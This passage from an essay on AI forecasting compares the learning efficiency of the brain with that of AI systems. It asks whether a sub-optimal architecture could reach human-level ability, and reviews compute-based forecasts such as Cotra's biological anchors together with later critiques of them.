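The second challenge, in 2024, had 31 entries. The best design combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. Entries that used more computation generally scored higher, so some were making up for scarce data with extra processing. No model trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines. For the third challenge, in 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over their text and allowed some models to learn from a larger model's feedback. New architectures and training tasks again tended to produce the best results.

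The gap looks smaller for grammar in these results than it does in the raw numbers. Much of what a large model learns from its trillions of words is knowledge of law, programming and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old has. But the tests cover only part of what a child can do with language. A 13-year-old can follow an unfamiliar argument, notice a lie and explain a joke, and no model trained on only as many words as a child encounters has come close to that.

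Children also learn from more than words. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, and suggests that language is easier to learn for someone who already knows what the words refer to. That is probably part of the explanation, but blind children also learn to speak fluently. Inherited knowledge cannot make up the difference directly, because the human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, whereas 11 trillion words at 10 bits each come to 110 trillion bits. The genome does have room for a good learning rule and a useful initial wiring plan.

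In other fields the gap is smaller or has closed. Cannell calculates that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, learned from about 400,000 games, ten times as many as a professional plays in a career. Its successor AlphaZero reached champion level after about 40,000 games, as many as the professional plays. But AlphaZero examined far more imagined positions for each move than a person could, so the brain still learned more from each position it considered.

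The brain may learn from little data partly because it has so many synapses. Cannell counts a lifetime's experience as about 10 billion moments and the brain's synapses as about 200 trillion, or 20,000 synapses for every moment. The Chinchilla models had one parameter for every 20 tokens. By that standard a brain is very large for its data, though scaling laws for Transformers need not apply to neurons. An animal cannot get more than a lifetime of experience, so it makes sense for evolution to add synapses if they help the animal learn faster. A company, by contrast, can collect more text, and it has to pay for every parameter each time the model answers.

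The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that present AI is sub-optimal than that the brain is. Children show that a physical system can learn a language well from 100 million words, and large language models are far from matching that. The comparison doesn't rule out a better learner that would need only 10 million.

### What the brain is for

Natural selection favored intelligence only when it helped animals survive and reproduce. The guppies that Kotrschal bred for larger brains produced fewer offspring, and flies that formed long-term memories while starving were less likely to survive. Human brains evolved under similar pressures, with a limited food supply and a skull that had to pass through the birth canal, but machines have neither constraint. Algebra is also too recent to have shaped human brains much. Yudkowsky remarks that people do computer science with brains mostly adapted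 to understanding and outwitting one another.

The two sides hardly differ on this point. Cannell says in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that his claims do not mean the human brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. His narrower claim, as *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* summarises it, is that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers. On that frontier, a design cannot improve in one respect, such as speed, without getting worse in another, such as energy use. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared the brain to birds, which fly very efficiently for the calories they eat but are slower than aircraft. The brain could likewise be an excellent design for 10 watts but a mediocre one when far more power is available.

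The evidence is strong that the brain falls short of unlimited rationality and of the best design for abstract reasoning. It very probably also contains arrangements that small evolutionary steps could not improve. Researchers still dispute whether it runs close to the best program for its own neurons. Resource-rational experiments and the design of early vision suggest that it does for some tasks. But the only other programs we can observe running on human neurons are those of other people, and some people do far better science with brains of about the same size. One reader cited von Neumann as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. Cannell rejected the example, and a single genius is weak evidence of the size of the gap. Still, for mathematics and science at least, most brains must fall short of what their neurons allow.

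## The case that a sub-optimal architecture can be enough

Deep Blue used far more computing power to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 than later programs needed to play at his level, so its design was far from the best possible. It was still the first machine to win a match against a reigning world champion. The first AI to reach human-level general ability may likewise have a mediocre design and run on a great deal of hardware.

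The argument that a sub-optimal architecture can be enough has four premises. Extra resources can partly make up for a poor design, the best designs are hard to find, resources keep getting cheaper, and the target is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to do a scientist's work, rather than the highest capability possible. If all four hold, developers will probably be able to afford to reach the target with a mediocre design before anyone finds an excellent one. The first system to reach it will then be sub-optimal, and better designs will later do the same work with fewer resources, or harder work with the same resources.

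### Computation as a substitute for design

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He says most researchers have worked as if their computing power would stay the same, in which case one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, computing becomes so much cheaper that programs able to use more of it overtake the others.

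Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to write programs that captured human understanding of the game, and he recalls their dismay when a simpler method based on deep search defeated Kasparov. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, notes that Sutton mainly favours search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which extracts patterns from data.

This history supports the first premise less than it seems to. Search and learning are themselves designs, and good ones in that they keep turning extra computation into extra capability. A chess program made only of hand-written rules moves sooner on a computer a thousand times faster, but it does not play better. Sutton's examples show that a program can win with very little built-in knowledge of the problem if its method scales, but not that any design will succeed with enough hardware.

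The LSTM seems to have a lower scaling exponent than the Transformer, and a design with that disadvantage may need more computation to reach the target than anyone can supply. *Moore's Law*, an entry in an unofficial wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a Go program that searches every possible continuation of the game. Such a program needs no insight into Go, but it would take vastly more computing power than the world has.

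Some abilities require a part that no amount of computation can replace. Suppose a system sees either a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, then a blank screen for a minute, and then has to report the digit. If nothing in the system carries information from one moment to the next, its answer cannot depend on the digit, so it will be right half the time, even with a million times as many parameters or operations. Adding a single bit of memory would let it answer correctly every time.

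Developers can often easily add a part they know is missing, for example by letting a model keep notes. The objection is more serious if human-level ability depends on a part that nobody has identified. The date of reaching human level would then depend on when someone discovered that part, and by then developers might have far more hardware than they needed. Their first complete system could be far above human level from the start.

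### One method or many

The history of the Transformer supports the premise that good designs are hard to find. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before anyone tried that design. Its inventors' experiments took little computation, so the difficulty was in knowing what to test.

The argument also requires that good-enough designs be much easier to find than the best ones, since otherwise the difficulty of finding a design would also delay reaching the target. Biology offers some support. Crows and apes have differently organised forebrains but solve many of the same problems, so more than one design can reach that level. Only one lineage has reached the human level, so there is much less reason to think that many designs could reach it.

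Whether a sub-optimal architecture can be enough may depend on what general intelligence consists of. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single efficient method works for most real-world problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, and a general intelligence has to combine many methods, each suited to a particular kind of problem. The table shows what each hypothesis implies for the search for better designs.

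| | Compact | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| What designers have to find | One efficient method | Many narrow methods, and a way to choose or create them |
| Effect of better prediction in one field | Better prediction in most other fields | Little change elsewhere |
| How a sub-optimal system might work | It uses a clumsy substitute for the method | It lacks some narrow methods or has poor versions of them |
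| Likely improvement afterwards | Sudden, if someone finds the method | Gradual, one field at a time |

The essay concludes that investment in intelligence would bring much larger returns if the compact hypothesis were true, because each improvement would help everywhere. If the ensemble hypothesis were true, companies might decide that a strongly superhuman system is not worth the money. A compact method might still be hard to find, since there are about 10^301 possible programs only 1,000 bits long.

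The essay's main evidence for the ensemble hypothesis comes from the human brain. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, while a much rarer condition leaves people able to tell faces apart but unable to recognise objects. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general method for recognising faces would not narrow in this way.

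These findings show that the adult brain contains specialised parts, but a general learning method could have produced them. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that the same tissue can learn very different skills. One reader of the essay proposed three categories instead of two: minds that use one process for everything, minds that build specialised processes when they need them, and minds with a fixed set. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to describe minds that build their own processes. But the procedure for building them could be compact. Improving it would help a person learn every new skill faster, without making them better at skills they had already learned.

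The essay also cites "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, any order of opening them finds it after 2.5 doors on average. If the prize is usually behind the left-hand door, a searcher who starts there does better. The real world has patterns of this kind, so, as the essay accepts, the theorems do not rule out a compact method. The essay suggests that such a method is more feasible in a more regular world. A reader objected that a world could have strong regularities that differ from field to field, in which case an ensemble would exploit them best.

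Another reader asked why an AI could not learn every field by running many copies in parallel. The ensemble hypothesis could favour a sub-optimal design here, because a system that learned each field inefficiently could still reach a high level in all of them if its owner could afford the computation.

### Cheap computation, limited text and the benefits of scarcity

Computation has become cheaper, but falling prices explain less than half of the growth in computation used for AI. At the rate Genewein's group estimate, cheaper hardware alone would take almost six years to provide ten times as much computation. Spending also cannot outgrow the economy for long. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and raised this 2.5-fold a year would be spending 1 per cent of the output of the United States in a little over six years.

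Resources other than computation may not get cheaper. If a design needed a hundred times as much good writing as present models use, its developers might not find enough at any price. They could use extra computation to get more out of limited data, for instance by training on the same text several times, but cheaper chips won't necessarily make up for a design that learns poorly from data.

Plentiful resources may also remove the pressure to find a better design. Some people argue that intelligence is largely the ability to form good abstractions, which are compressed descriptions that omit unimportant detail. Good abstractions take a lot of work to find, so on this view a mind will keep storing more patterns of the kind it already has, and will be forced to find better abstractions only when it runs out of room.

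For example, a table of the sums of all million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 would take about 11 million bits, far more than the rule for adding digits and carrying. A system with room for the table can answer every question in that range without the rule, but it fails on larger numbers. If the system is too small to hold the table, it has to find the rule to answer them all, even within that range.

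Supporters apply the same reasoning to human evolution. Walking upright limited the width of the hips and therefore the size of a baby's head, so our ancestors had to use their brains better, whereas elephants could grow larger brains. Language models have so far developed more by getting larger than by using their size better.

The evolutionary argument for the scarcity view is weak, because hominid brains grew about fourfold while capacity was supposedly scarce. Too little capacity can also prevent abstraction, as it did for the small-memory learner in Cantlon and Piantadosi's computer model. A learner probably benefits most when it has enough capacity to find a rule but too little to manage without one. The BabyLM challenges modestly support the scarcity view, since entrants benefited from changing their architectures when training text was strictly limited.

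Scarcity would undermine the case for sub-optimal designs only if human-level ability requires abstractions that developers will not look for while computation is cheap. That seems doubtful, because companies already look for better designs while they build larger computers. Any saving lets them do more with the same money.

### The value of a fixed target

Developers can reach a fixed target once the computation available to them matches what their design needs. Suppose the best possible design could reach human-level ability with 10^24 operations of training, while present designs are a million times less efficient and need 10^30. The largest training run uses 10^26. If the computation available grows 3.6-fold a year and designs become three times as efficient each year, developers will have enough in just under four years. Their designs will by then be about 70 times as efficient as present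 ones, but will still need about 14,000 times as much computation as the best possible design.

The starting figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. Unless designers find the best design before hardware is powerful enough for a worse one to work, the first system will leave some room for improvement. If that system is itself a good designer, how quickly it could be improved depends partly on something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

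Some developers do not have a fixed target. If their rivals keep improving, as cyber-attackers do, a poor design that was good enough last year may now be useless. "Human level" is not a single target either, since a system may do a scientist's calculations long before it can choose a worthwhile question. The assumption of a fixed target is most accurate for questions about when AI will first be able to do a specific kind of work, which is what forecasters usually ask.

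### Forecasts that start from the brain

Several forecasts assume that a worse design can succeed with more computation. They take the human brain as an example of a system that works, estimate its computation, and allow for machines with better or worse designs.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain at any task. His main method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, the synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks the same range plausibly also covers learning and the processes that determine when neurons fire.

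As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from the retina, the layer of the eye that begins to process images. An old estimate of the retina's work implied 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, but recent neural network models of the retina implied 10^16 to 10^20. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine needs more than 10^21.

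Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. His estimate also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could perform 10^15 operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 400 times as many. No machine of that time came close to human ability across most tasks, so hardware on this scale was not sufficient by itself.

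Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses Carlsmith's work to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, she estimates how much computation the brain performs and how much it would take to train a neural network that performs as much, then adjusts for better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending.

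Her central estimate for running the model is 10^16 operations for each second's worth of human thought. This is ten times her estimate for the brain, an allowance for the quality of 2020 architectures. The training computation is

F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second of thought, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs to learn from. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of thought it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It could be about a second for choosing the next word, or years for running a business.

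If F is 10^16, P is 3 × 10^14, the horizon is 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), and the model needs one data point per parameter, training takes about 10^35 operations. Cotra was very unsure about the horizon, so she divided this approach into three horizon ranges and added other ways of reading the evidence from biology. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the medians and weights.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Median operations | Weight |
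|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A person's learning up to age 32, with allowances for worse designs | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes of thought | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
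| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low. The overall median date was about 2050.

The lifetime anchor shows how much the allowance for poor design can matter. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 32 years, but Cotra's median estimate is 10,000 times higher. This is partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that existing systems were already transformative.

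*Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a criticism of such comparisons by a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. He says Cotra estimated the gap at about 300-fold, more than the tenfold allowance in her neural network anchors. He points out that the estimate came from examples such as dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. Most of the examples had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have led to much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. This is a strong objection to the size of the allowance, which is supposed to describe the designs of a particular time.

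In 2022 Cannell proposed a simpler measure. He multiplied the operations a system performs per second by the time it spends learning, and claimed that the capability of the best systems is proportional to the product. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, each capable of 100 operations a second, and matures in about a million seconds, which gives about 10^17 operations.

| System | Operations during learning |
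|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a 2020 language model | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human at about 30 | 10^25 |

Cannell's evidence is that this measure ranks brains and AI systems in roughly the order people would expect. But the claim implies that a person is 500 times as capable as a raven, which a ranking cannot establish. The measure also applies only to flexible and efficient designs, so much of the effect of architecture is already included in the choice of which systems to count.

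Because Cannell added no large penalty for poor design, he expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, much sooner than Cotra did. The largest training runs have since passed 10^25 operations, yet models remain weaker than people at some work that requires judgement. Matching the computation a person uses to learn was therefore not enough to match human ability, although his forecast period has six more years to run.

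### How far a poor design moves the date

When computing resources grow exponentially, even a very inefficient design causes a fairly short delay. Suppose the target takes 10^35 operations with the designs of 2020, when the largest training run used about 10^23. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10^12, or twelve tenfold steps. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, each step takes 1.8 years. A design that needs ten times as many operations adds one step, so it delays the result by 1.8 years.

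| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 2020, no penalty | Tenfold penalty | Hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 21.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 | 12.6 | 13.6 |

At the lower growth rate, a tenfold penalty moves the date from 2041 to 2043. At the higher rate, it delays the date by less than a year. The delay would be longer if growth slowed. Once spending reached its limit and rose only with the economy, by 3 per cent a year, Cotra's assumptions about cheaper chips and better algorithms would give growth of about 1.8-fold a year. The same penalty would then delay the date by almost four years.

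A design that takes ten times as much computation to run may take more than ten times as much to train. In Cotra's formula, such a model has ten times as many parameters and therefore needs more data. If data rises in proportion to parameters, training takes 100 times as much computation, so the hundredfold column applies.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the record so far

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. The brain shows how much computation one design needs, and he saw no reason why another design should need a similar amount. He parodied the method by pointing out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

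Yudkowsky also denied that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent the invention of new kinds of design. *Bio Anchors*, another entry in the Astral Codex Ten wiki, quotes his argument from an imaginary dialogue. If algorithms had become about 50 times as efficient since before deep learning, the older techniques should have been able to match any achievement of 2021 with 50 times the computing power. He thought this plainly false. The LSTM supports him to some extent, because its handicap seems to grow with scale.

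*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions Cotra never made about how developers would build transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the weaknesses critics have raised but values the method for setting limits on the date. This is a better use of the method, though the limits are not firm. Carlsmith's bridge example shows why the brain does not set a minimum for the computing power needed, and a design that lacks some essential part could need more than any proposed maximum.

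Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra's predictions of the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation were roughly right. But her assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the forecast, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, which was about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

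Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her forecasting model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which understated progress at the frontier because its target was easy, and then assumed even slower progress for a transformative AI system. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist pointed out that this part of the forecast relied on one paper about image recognition. AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn warned that the forecasting model was overconfident because it treated such rates as single fixed numbers.

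The choice of anchors turned out to matter less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but is not yet transformative.

Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 in 2022, and Davidson's model gave 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current expectations, but those expectations are not independent evidence, because forecasters who expect AI soon have seen the same rapid growth. Transformative AI has not arrived, so only the inputs to these forecasts have been tested.

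Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than she expected or researchers would invent something else first. Alexander sees no new paradigm so far, and does not count the longer reasoning that models began to use in 2024 as one. On his account, progress has come from more computation and steady improvements to existing designs, much as one would expect if sub-optimal architectures can be enough. But the forecasts went wrong mainly because those designs improved much faster than expected, so a forecaster who thinks a poor design will be enough still has to estimate how fast it will improve.
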